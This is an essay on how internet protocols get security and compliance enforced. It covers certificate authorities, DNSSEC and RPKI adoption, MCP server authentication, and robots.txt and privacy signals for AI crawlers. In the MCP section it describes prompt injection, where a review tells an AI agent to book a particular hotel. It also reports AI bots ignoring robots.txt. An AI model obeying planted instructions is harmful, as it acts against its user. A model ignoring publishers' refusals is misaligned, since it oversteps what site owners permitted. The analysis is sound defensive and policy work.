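When Alice visits her airline's website over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, her browser has to check that it has reached the airline and not somebody who controls the airport Wi-Fi. The airline's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, keep the most important lists.

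The weakness is that an authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any site in the world. A careless authority saves money on checks, but this may harm visitors to a site that has never dealt with it. This is an enforcement problem, and for years careless authorities were unlikely to be caught.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Somebody used that certificate to intercept Gmail traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. It became public in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a built-in record of which authorities Google used, and DigiNotar was not among them. Browser makers stopped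 trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Because Dutch government sites also relied on DigiNotar, Microsoft kept the update that removed it from being released in the Netherlands for a week, at the government's request.

People had learned of the attack largely by luck. Google engineers then designed a system of public certificate logs called Certificate Transparency, and the IETF published the design in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to logs that anyone can read, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts. The airline can now watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

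The people who run a log can't delete an entry without detection either. The log computes a short digital fingerprint of every certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint covers everything. Changing any entry changes the final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the log needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because doubling 30 times gives about a billion.

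The logs made breaches visible, and browser makers could punish an authority by removing it from their lists. In 2015, the logs showed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without Google's permission, which Symantec said were tests. In early 2017, an outside researcher found more suspicious certificates in the logs. Google said that Symantec's weak supervision had put at least 30,000 certificates in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to wrongly issuing 127. Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages, ending in October 2018, and the other browser makers made similar plans. Symantec sold its certificate business before the end of 2017.

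Entrust committed a less dramatic offence in 2024, when it issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to a policy document, then delayed cancelling them because that would have disrupted its customers. Google pointed to years of similar failures and broken promises, and announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a date in November. Mozilla and Apple did much the same. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so the penalty mostly affected Entrust's future sales. The browser makers had to show only that Entrust had broken the rules and didn't reliably correct its mistakes, whereas a regulator would have needed a long time to prove that a missing link had harmed anybody.

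### Who made the browser makers judges?

The European Union challenged this arrangement when it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity. Article 45 required browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that national governments supervise, and to display the website owner's legal identity. Supporters of the article, including European certificate authorities, objected that a few browser makers, nearly all American, decide which authorities the world trusts. These companies write the rules, judge breaches and impose the penalty, and an authority they remove cannot appeal to an independent body. Google also runs its own certificate authority.

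The industry's joint forum is only a limited check on browser makers. In 2019, certificate authorities there voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the authorities had to comply.

Browser makers replied that they publish their rules, that many arguments over an authority's failures take place in public, and that they need to be able to act within hours. In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers supported them in an open letter, warning that under the draft, a browser might be unable to remove a government-approved authority even if it helped that government intercept traffic. Because an authority can issue certificates for any site, one bad approval would put people in every country at risk.

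The final law, adopted in 2024, still requires browsers to recognise these certificates. But it lets browser makers take precautionary measures when they have substantiated security concerns, and its preamble leaves them free to choose how they secure connections. A browser can therefore use such a certificate to show who owns a site without relying on it for encryption.

The reply is convincing for a case like DigiNotar, where waiting for a court would have exposed more people to surveillance. It is weaker for Symantec and Entrust, whose removals took months, enough time for an independent body to hear an appeal. Openness lets outsiders see how browser makers use their power, but not overrule their decisions.

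### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

Both successes depended on a small number of software makers whose default settings reached nearly everyone. Engineers also largely agreed on what counted as failure, whether it was a line too congested to be useful or a certificate that the site's owner never requested. Certificate authorities that broke the rules could be removed from browsers' lists. Senders that took too much bandwidth risked only lost packets or bad publicity, which is probably why they complied less consistently.

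AI agents meet the condition about defaults fairly well. A few companies make most of the leading models, and many developers build on the same MCP software kits. Those kits could include a rule for handling overloaded servers, such as doubling the wait after each refused call. Such a rule may be needed, because Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* that the number of links can grow with the square of the number of agents. A thousand agents that all talk to each other form 499,500 pairs. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula and Vint Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP, call for an AI equivalent of TCP's congestion control.

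Such a rule has a good chance of working, since Alice and the airline both benefit if the airline's server stays up. But it would have to count the people or companies behind the agents rather than the agents themselves. Mega got around fair sharing by opening extra connections, and an operator can start a hundred copies of an agent almost as easily. An agent that writes its own code could also bypass the kit's limits, which very few users of Berkeley Unix would have known how to do.

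Detection is much harder for most other agent problems. Du and colleagues list the lack of shared auditing as a weakness of MCP, and A2A hides an agent's inner workings from other agents. Certificate logs work because the airline knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise a false one. A misunderstanding about what Alice meant by "next Friday" is harder to detect because there is no comparable record to check it against.

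Gatekeepers control only some of what agents do. A payment network can refuse an agent's purchases or cut off a merchant that cheats visiting agents. But nobody needs the AAIF's permission to run an agent, so the AAIF has no equivalent of the browsers' lists. If an airline exaggerates its agent's abilities on the agent card and no payment follows, there is currently no widely used log for recording the false claim and no list from which to remove the airline.

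## Why do finished security fixes go unused for decades?

A certificate protects Alice only if the airline's website uses HTTPS, and for most of the web's history, most websites didn't. The IETF published the HTTPS specification in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. Fixes for other basic weaknesses of the internet have been harder to get adopted. Engineers finished one of them in 2000 too, but its adoption has not visibly increased since at least 2013.

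### A network for people who trusted each other

Security was not a priority for the internet's designers. In the 1970s, few people owned a computer, and access for anyone outside academia seemed far-fetched. Bucknall and colleagues quote an argument that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky". Security barriers would have hindered information sharing, and these users had the skills to get past them anyway.

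In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. The Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those on the internet. It relied mostly on faulty programs and weak passwords, which each site could fix for itself.

The flaws that Steve Bellovin described in a 1989 paper were harder to fix because they were in the TCP/IP protocols that every computer shared. For example, the protocols could not verify a packet's source address. Some computers accepted commands from any machine with a trusted address, so an impostor could sometimes run commands on them without logging in.

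### Practical and economic obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues sort the obstacles to adding security later into two kinds. Practical obstacles arise when the secure version costs money, slows things down, interrupts service or doesn't work with older machines. Supporting both versions helps with compatibility, but attackers can then exploit the old one.

An obstacle is economic when a party could afford the fix but has little reason to install it. The benefit may go to others, or may arrive only after others have installed it too. Buyers also tend to compare a secure version they must pay for with the insecure one they already have for free, even if they would have paid the same price had there been no alternative.

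The four fixes below differ mainly in who has to do the work and who is safer as a result.

| Fix | Published | What it does | Who pays | Who benefits | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Encrypts web traffic and verifies the site | The website | The website and its visitors | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Signs the records that translate domain names into addresses | Domain owners, who sign, and internet providers, who check | People who look up a signed domain through a provider that checks | 7% of domains signed, 36% of users covered by checks |
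| RPKI | 2012 | Certifies which network may announce a block of addresses | Address holders, who sign, and other networks, who check | Address holders and anyone trying to reach them | About two thirds of routes signed, 27% of test points protected by checks |
| Source-address filtering | 2000 | Blocks packets with forged source addresses | The network the packets leave | Other networks | About three quarters of tested networks |

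The percentages in the last column are not comparable with each other. The three-quarters figure for filtering overstates the protection it gives, because attackers can still send forged packets from the remaining quarter.

### Filters that mostly protect other people

In BCP 38, the IETF advises networks to block forged packets before they leave, which the ten networks in the earlier example had no incentive to do. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, measures how many comply, using software that volunteers run on their own connections. Its *State of IP Spoofing* shows that 202 of the 777 networks tested in the year to November 2026, or 26%, let at least some forged packets out. *Initial Longitudinal Analysis of IP Source Spoofing Capability on the Internet* (Beverly, Koga and claffy, 2013) had estimated about 25%, and Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found at least a quarter in the year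 to August 2019. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the true level could be quite different, but there is no sign of improvement in 13 years.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher figure, with no outbound filtering in 85.8% of the networks it could measure. Some of its methods can detect only networks that fail to filter, which pushes the figure up.

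Economics only partly explains why these fixes go unused. A network can also filter *incoming* packets that falsely claim to come from inside it, which protects the network itself. Yet Wang and colleagues found no such filtering in 66.6% of networks and consistent filtering in only 3.9%, so self-interest isn't enough to make it common. Neglect, or fear of blocking real customers by mistake, must be part of the reason.

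Publicity has had limited success. CAIDA sends network operators a monthly list of networks that let forged packets out. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) credited six networks in the United States and Canada with fixing the problem that month.

A voluntary scheme called MANRS asks its members to filter, like the club of five in the ten-network example. Wang and colleagues found that 37.5% of members consistently filtered outbound traffic, compared with 10.1% of other networks. The scheme may have caused some of this difference, but careful networks are also more likely to join. Just over half of the members they measured did not filter at all, and only 1.6% of the world's networks belong to MANRS.

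### Signing and checking

DNSSEC and RPKI each protect people only if one group publishes signed records and another group checks them.

DNSSEC protects the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find the address behind a name like the airline's. A forged answer could send Alice to an impostor's computer. With DNSSEC, the airline signs its records, and the server that looks up names for Alice, which her internet provider usually runs, checks the signature. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reported in *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) that these checks covered 36% of users in 2025, but only 7% of domains had working signatures. Airlines and providers would each gain more from adopting DNSSEC if the other did so first. At the 2025 levels, an airline that signs protects about a third of its visitors, and a provider that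 starts checking protects its customers on about one domain in 14.

HTTPS also reduces the need for DNSSEC, because Alice's browser would normally notice that the impostor has no certificate for the airline's name.

The practical obstacles are also considerable. Domain owners have to replace their keys from time to time and coordinate this with the registry above them. A mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) calls this a maintenance commitment without an end date. It tested 905 domains and found signatures on 33.8% of government domains outside the United States, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. The sample is small and the sectors were hand-picked, but the cloud companies' low rate suggests that skill is not the main constraint. The article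 argues that it matters more whether maintaining DNSSEC is somebody's job.

Software could do most of that job. The registries for Swiss, Swedish and several other national domains already update the necessary records automatically. The registry for .com, which has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total, needs approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to do the same. ICANN's security advisers had asked for clearer operating rules. Engineers at the IETF have since published them, but ICANN has not yet decided.

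RPKI deals with routes. Networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. Without a check, a network can announce somebody else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for them. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the statement.

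Signing has spread much faster than checking. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in February 2026, signed statements supported 60.3% of routes, but only 26.6% of test points were on connections that rejected invalid routes. APNIC suggests that signing carries little risk and has clear benefits for the signer, while a network that rejects routes may cut its customers off from a legitimate site because somebody else filled in a record wrongly. About 2% of routes fail the check, and configuration errors seem to cause many of these failures. Signing does carry some risk, though. A misconfigured record took all of North Korea's small internet offline in March 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

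RPKI has an advantage over source-address filtering because a few large networks can protect everybody else. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because many major carriers refuse to pass them on. A central body can also sign for many networks at once. China's national registry did this for the country's main providers in 2026, and the share of Chinese routes with signed statements rose from 4% to 81% in under four months. Elsewhere, service providers have begun to require signed statements from their customers, and *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) gives this as one reason for the growth in North America. By the end of June, signed statements covered 67% of routes worldwide, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

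### How HTTPS became normal

In the early 2000s, a website owner who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate and install it, which even experts found difficult. Online shops did so because the payment card industry required it. A newspaper or a chess club had little reason to bother, since most visitors would not notice the difference.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in 2015 and offered software that obtains and renews them automatically. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browsers started to warn people about pages that didn't use it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

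These changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Let's Encrypt removed the main practical obstacles. The warnings gave sites an economic reason to switch, because staying on HTTP now risked losing visitors, whereas before only the visitors had borne the risk. The federal mandate applied directly to a small part of the web, so it probably contributed less.

DNSSEC has no equivalent of the browser warning. Alice can't see whether the airline has signed its domain, and if a check fails, she sees only a site that won't load.

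HTTPS use has hardly grown since 2020. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to home routers and office networks, where certificates are hard to get because many networks use the same private addresses, which nobody owns. Chrome's engineers also contacted the companies behind the most HTTP traffic on public sites, and concluded that for many of them switching to HTTPS was not especially hard but had never received attention. The switch may get attention now that Chrome has started asking all users for permission before it opens an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

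The browser makers that punished careless certificate authorities can also force upgrades quickly. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates from authorities that use one type of key. After that, visitors to sites still using those certificates will see a full-page warning.

### Adding security to MCP

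MCP has already repeated this history on a small scale. Its first specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check who was calling them, because MCP began as a way to connect tools on the user's own computer. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth, an existing standard that lets users give a program access to their accounts without sharing their passwords.

OAuth requires a service to know which program is requesting access. Registering every program by hand is impractical when any agent might call any server, so the MCP specification recommended *dynamic client registration*, which lets a program register itself when it first connects. This made server operators responsible for checking these programs, and many lacked the expertise.

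In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of those they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer and business records. They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found registration flaws in 115. Nearly all of these accepted registrations from strangers with too few checks, which could help an attacker get into a user's account.

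The 96.6% applies only to the MCP servers the researchers tested. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the researchers tested only those they could follow through a complete login. Weak OAuth security is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

Many developers may have built only the minimum they needed to connect. This fits the difference between coordination problems, where a server that garbles its messages fails at once, and enforcement problems, where a server that skips a security check still works for both legitimate users and attackers.

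In November 2025, MCP switched to a new preferred method, in which a program identifies itself with a web address where its maker has published its details. The server can then at least see who controls that address. But the specification kept dynamic registration as a fallback, because removing it would have cut off existing software. Zhou and colleagues want the specification to label the fallback as high-risk and require extra safeguards. While the fallback remains, a server's owner can put off the change, as website owners put off HTTPS.

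In April 2026, a dispute arose over who should do the security work. The company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits start local servers by running a command from a configuration file without checking it. Someone who could influence the file could make the computer run other software. One proposed fix would have allowed agent applications to launch only servers with a verified description. Anthropic replied that MCP's design assumes a trusted configuration, so each application's developers must protect it. An update to MCP's security policy then clarified this.

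Anthropic's position is defensible, since an intruder who can change Alice's configuration files can often do other damage too. But it leaves the work to every application developer, even though changing a few kits would reach nearly all of them, and the record of HTTPS and source-address filtering suggests that many developers won't do it. The proposed fix also posed a serious practical problem, because it would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its author published a description, and this problem grows as more servers are created.

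Bucknall and colleagues use these episodes to warn that MCP could build up a security deficit like the internet's, but they acknowledge they haven't shown that one exists. The survey by Zhou and colleagues doesn't show it either, because it found many flaws in a young protocol at one point in time, and developers may fix them. Counting how many servers still depend on dynamic registration each year would provide better evidence.

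### What a certificate for an MCP server would have to prove

Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying what worked for HTTPS. Somebody could offer free, automatic scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official kits could warn users by default when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies and government agencies could require certification for critical servers.

Certifying that an MCP server is honest would be much harder than certifying websites was. Let's Encrypt only has to check that the applicant controls the domain, which a program can do in seconds. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark behaved well through 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside computer. A scan of any of the first 15 versions would probably have found nothing wrong.

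Even with a secure connection to a trustworthy server, agents have a weakness that browsers don't. An agent's model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so words in a web page or a tool's description can change what the agent does. Suppose Alice's agent reads reviews on a genuine travel site, and one review includes an instruction for agents to book a particular hotel. The agent may book that hotel even if it's wrong for Alice, although the site's certificate is valid and nobody altered the page in transit.

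Engineers have no robust fix for this. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to phishing, in which a criminal deceives a person rather than attacking the protocol. Because the models inside agents change often, a defence that works on one model may fail on the next. HTTPS spread slowly, but website owners could install it knowing it would still work the following year.

Secure protocols are still necessary. Even if Alice's agent ignored every planted instruction, a stranger could read her bookings directly from a server that doesn't require a login.

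## What happens when a protocol carries a request that nobody must obey?

A login can keep strangers away from Alice's bookings, but the airline wants everybody to read its timetable. If it doesn't want AI companies to train models on that page, it would usually publish a note asking them not to. Protocols have carried such requests since the 1990s. Browsers have sent websites two almost identical privacy requests, one with legal force and one without, and comparing them is a fairly good test of what law adds.

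### A privacy code that websites got wrong

The W3C finished the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in April 2002. Cranor, a privacy researcher who helped lead the work, describes it as a standard format for a website's privacy policy, so that a browser can compare the policy with the user's wishes and warn her of any mismatch. A site could also send a "compact policy", a string of short codes about its use of cookies.

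Internet Explorer 6 read these codes and, by default, blocked third-party cookies that arrived without a compact policy or with one that disclosed certain uses of personal data. A site therefore gained by sending a reassuring code, whether or not it was true. The browser could not check what the company did with the data.

Some people saw the loophole before the standard was final. One proposed compact policy would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code that basically meant "just kidding" (Cranor, 2002). Cranor warned that US regulators might well treat this as deception.

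*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) later examined how websites used the codes. It found errors at 11,176 of 33,139 sites, or about a third, according to IGERT's summary of the research, *Errors in privacy policies*. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which people had recommended as a way around cookie blocking. The true share of misleading codes was probably higher, because the researchers' software looked for misspelt or contradictory codes and could not detect false codes that were correctly written.

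Most sites never used P3P. In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues found P3P on 10% of sites in the top 20 results for typical searches and 21% for shopping searches.

### Do Not Track

P3P relied on websites to describe themselves, whereas Do Not Track carried a request from the user. If Alice switched it on, her browser added the line `DNT: 1` to its requests for pages and ads. In 2011, the W3C set up a group to agree on what the line meant and how websites should respond to it.

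By 2018, all the major browsers had a setting for Do Not Track, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Deciding how websites should respond was harder, and the group addressed that in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), which set out practices that a website could claim to follow.

The parties could not agree on what counted as "tracking". Suppose Alice reads about Los Angeles hotels on a newspaper's site, and an advertising company sees the visit. Advertisers were willing to stop using the visit to choose her ads, but they wanted to keep recording it to count views and detect fraud. Privacy advocates thought that recording the visit was already tracking. The parties also disagreed about whether the rules should cover the newspaper. A rule that covered only third parties, such as the advertising company, would favour companies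 like Google and Facebook, which people visit directly.

Microsoft caused another dispute in 2012 by turning the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that a signal users had not chosen did not express their preferences. The main American advertising alliance left the group the following year.

Schunter's *W3C TPWG Update* lists enforcement as outside the group's scope. A 2013 California law only required websites to disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal. A company could comply by writing in its privacy policy that it did not respond, and many did.

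The W3C's Do Not Track group closed in January 2019. Its final document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, cites insufficient deployment as the reason the work went no further. Browsers had already added the setting, so it was mostly websites that had not adopted the standard.

### The same signal with a duty attached

In October 2020, a group of privacy companies, publishers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control, which adds one line, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to the requests a browser sends. By then, the California Consumer Privacy Act gave residents the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal data, and the state's regulations required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request to stop.

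| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| **What the browser sends** | `DNT: 1` | `Sec-GPC: 1` |
| **What it asks** | Do not track me | Do not sell or share my data |
| **Who defined the key terms** | A W3C group that advertisers had left | California's lawmakers and regulators |
| **Duty of a website in California** | Disclose how it responds | Treat the signal as an opt-out |
| **Penalty for ignoring the signal** | None | Civil penalties |

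The state enforced the duty for the first time in August 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Sephora let other companies collect data about visitors to its site in return for advertising and analytics services. California's attorney general counted this as a sale, and alleged that Sephora had ignored opt-out signals sent through Global Privacy Control. Sephora paid $1.2 million and agreed to honour the signal. In 2025, the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in cases that included failures to honour opt-outs.

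These sums are small for companies of this size. If a large retailer put its chance of a $1.2 million settlement at 5%, its expected loss would be $60,000, probably less than the data is worth to it. But if the state chooses to examine a site, the chance of detection is much higher than 5%. An investigator can visit with the signal on and record which advertising companies still receive data, much as Lessig imagined the government checking websites with a browser in "kids mode". A company that has already built the opt-out link the law also requires can connect the signal to it fairly cheaply.

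Compliance is still far from complete. Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025 and found that 12 appeared to keep targeting shoppers who had opted out. The sample was small, and the testers had to infer the targeting from the ads they saw.

Until recently the signal's reach was also limited because Chrome and Safari had no built-in setting for it. A California law passed in October 2025 requires browser makers to offer one from January 2027. They don't have to turn it on by default, so many people will probably never send the signal.

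Websites that had ignored one short line began to act on another, so the message format was not what held Do Not Track back. Penalties may not have been the only reason for the change. California also defined "sale" in a statute, which settled the argument that had stalled the W3C, and it asked for less than many privacy advocates had wanted from Do Not Track. By 2020, websites also had more software for handling privacy choices, and the public was more worried about data. The clearest difference between the two cases is that a legislature could impose a definition on advertisers who disagreed with it, whereas the W3C needed their cooperation.

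### Robots.txt and the bargain behind it

Robots.txt, the best-known voluntary signal on the web, worked for decades without a state such as California requiring anyone to obey it. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to 1993 and 1994, when automated programs overloaded websites with rapid requests. Martijn Koster, a software engineer in Britain, proposed that each site publish a file listing the parts that such programs should avoid. Members of a mailing list agreed on the format in June 1994, and the original text described it as "not enforced by anybody". The IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, only in September 2022.

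A crawler, a program that collects web pages, is supposed to fetch robots.txt before anything else on a site. The file contains groups of rules, each addressed to a named crawler or, with an asterisk, to all crawlers without a group of their own. If the airline names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and writes `Disallow: /` underneath, it asks GPTBot to stay away from the whole site. When two rules conflict, the one that matches more of the page's address wins.

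Search engines had good reasons to comply. They sent visitors to the sites they crawled, and site owners who lost patience with a crawler could block it. AI changes this bargain because a chatbot may answer a question so fully that the user never visits the source site, which still pays to serve the crawler's requests.

Websites quickly began blocking AI crawlers. When OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023, 5% of the 1,000 largest sites blocked it, and a year later 35.7% did. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it examined blocked Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive many AI developers have used for training.

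### How many crawlers comply?

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, reported that 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Rijo reports 15% for AI fetchers in Europe in 2026. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figures may differ partly because they cover different kinds of bots.

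Independent evidence also suggests that compliance is patchy. In 2025, researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on a group of websites and watched how self-declared bots responded. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

A low share of requests for robots.txt is weak evidence that crawlers ignore the file. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites data showing that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per publisher per day. RFC 9309 lets a crawler rely on a saved copy for 24 hours, so a crawler that read 10,000 pages a day and checked the file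 once would be fully compliant, even though only 0.01% of its requests were for robots.txt.

### When the user sends the bot

Some of the measured disobedience depends on what counts as a crawler. When someone asks ChatGPT about a particular page, a separate OpenAI program fetches it. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports data showing that this program reached sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply because a user started the fetch.

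This argument has some force. If Alice opened the airline's timetable in a browser, nobody would expect the browser to check robots.txt, and an agent that opens the same page for her is doing the same job. The file was meant for programs that crawl the web by themselves. But the comparison weakens when Alice asks one question and her agent opens 80 pages to answer it. She didn't choose those pages and won't see the ads on them, and the load on the websites is much the same as from a crawler.

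RFC 9309 can't settle this, because a site and an agent's operator can both read the same robots.txt file correctly and still disagree about whether it applies. A site would also have to recognise the agent before it could treat it differently, and new schemes for signing bots' requests cryptographically are meant to make that possible. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent raises the related question of whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a site.

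### Engineers try to define AI training

The IETF created its AI Preferences group in January 2025 to give websites a standard way to state how AI systems may use their content. The group's charter, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, leaves out technical enforcement and audits of AI training. The group planned to finish within the year.

In September 2025, the group issued a last call, the final request for objections before a document advances. The objections were so fundamental that the group had to reconsider its whole approach. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), one objection was that AI is a technique, so a preference against AI resembles a preference against software written in the programming language Python. Search engines use AI even to produce an ordinary list of links, so a publisher that refused all AI could unintentionally remove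 its website from search results.

At a meeting in Zürich, members tried to define uses by a system's output. A website could state separate preferences about training a large general-purpose model, about AI-generated output, and about search results that link to the source and quote it word for word. A month later in Montreal, the group was "back to square one", according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record. Members could not agree on a catch-all category for automated processing. Some website owners wanted one so they wouldn't have to foresee every new use. Others pointed out that it could cover screen readers and captioning tools for disabled people, which few website owners want to ban.

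By March 2026, the group had removed most of the contested terms. Criticism also continued outside the meetings. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Noble (2026) argued that automated access is essential to journalists, researchers and watchdogs.

The drafts also changed what they say about ignoring a preference. The December 2025 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed reasons that could justify doing so, including research, safety and accessibility. The September 2026 draft (Keller and Thomson, 2026) omits the list. It states that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow" a preference and leaves that choice to others. It also warns in capital letters that its contents do not reflect consensus.

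That version has three categories.

- *AI training* means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- *AI use* means giving content to such a model when the user did not provide it directly.
- *Search* means using content to direct people to its source, without summarising it. A website that allows search also allows the training of models that serve only this purpose, even if it refuses AI training in general.

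The second category now depends on fine distinctions. The preference applies if Alice's agent finds the airline's timetable by itself, but not if she pastes the timetable into a chat, because then she has provided it directly. The group still has an open issue about whether the preference applies when she gives the agent a link.

These disputes aren't mainly about wording. Several participants in Montreal argued that weighing publishers' interests against users' interests was a job for legislatures.

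### Four companies go ahead without the IETF

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, had submitted it to the IETF the same day. In Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a website adds a group to its robots.txt file as usual, but addresses it to a purpose instead of a crawler:

```
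User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

With these lines, the airline would refuse all participating companies permission to train AI on anything except its press pages. Until now it has had to name each company's crawler separately and add new ones as they appeared. The syntax of robots.txt stays the same, so existing software can read the new lines.

*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start supporting the opt-out signal on 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic had begun work but gave no date. The signal will have a broader effect at Google, where it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages.

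The proposal has no official standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that adoption by companies this large could make it the standard in practice. She also notes that they left out a matching way for a website to accept search while refusing other uses, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market.

Abu-Fadel collected further complaints from publishers' representatives. One said that companies had backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, which was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Another pointed out that the companies had not promised to stop buying data from outside scrapers or using archives like Common Crawl. Meta has not committed to the signal.

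A training preference is also harder to check than an ordinary robots.txt rule. The airline can check its server records to see whether GPTBot fetched a forbidden page. If a crawler may fetch the page for search but not for training, the records look the same whether or not the company trains on it.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, can partly enforce a site's request not to be used for AI training. Since September 2026, its customers have been able to publish a no-training preference and have Cloudflare block crawlers used only for training. But Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Cloudflare lets those crawlers through under this setting because blocking them would lose the site its search traffic.

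A regulator has more leverage over a company that websites can't realistically block. By June 2026, Britain's competition authority had imposed a binding requirement on Google, and Google was testing a control that lets websites opt out of AI features in search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

### The legal force of robots.txt

European law gives a training opt-out legal force. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies with lawful access to a work may generally copy it for computer analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Once a valid signal reserves that use, companies need consent to copy the work for it. The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and allows fines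 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to follow later IETF versions that prove workable and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. Meta refused to sign the code, which the Internet Society's *AI Preferences (aipref)* describes as voluntary, while noting heavy EU pressure on companies to adopt it.

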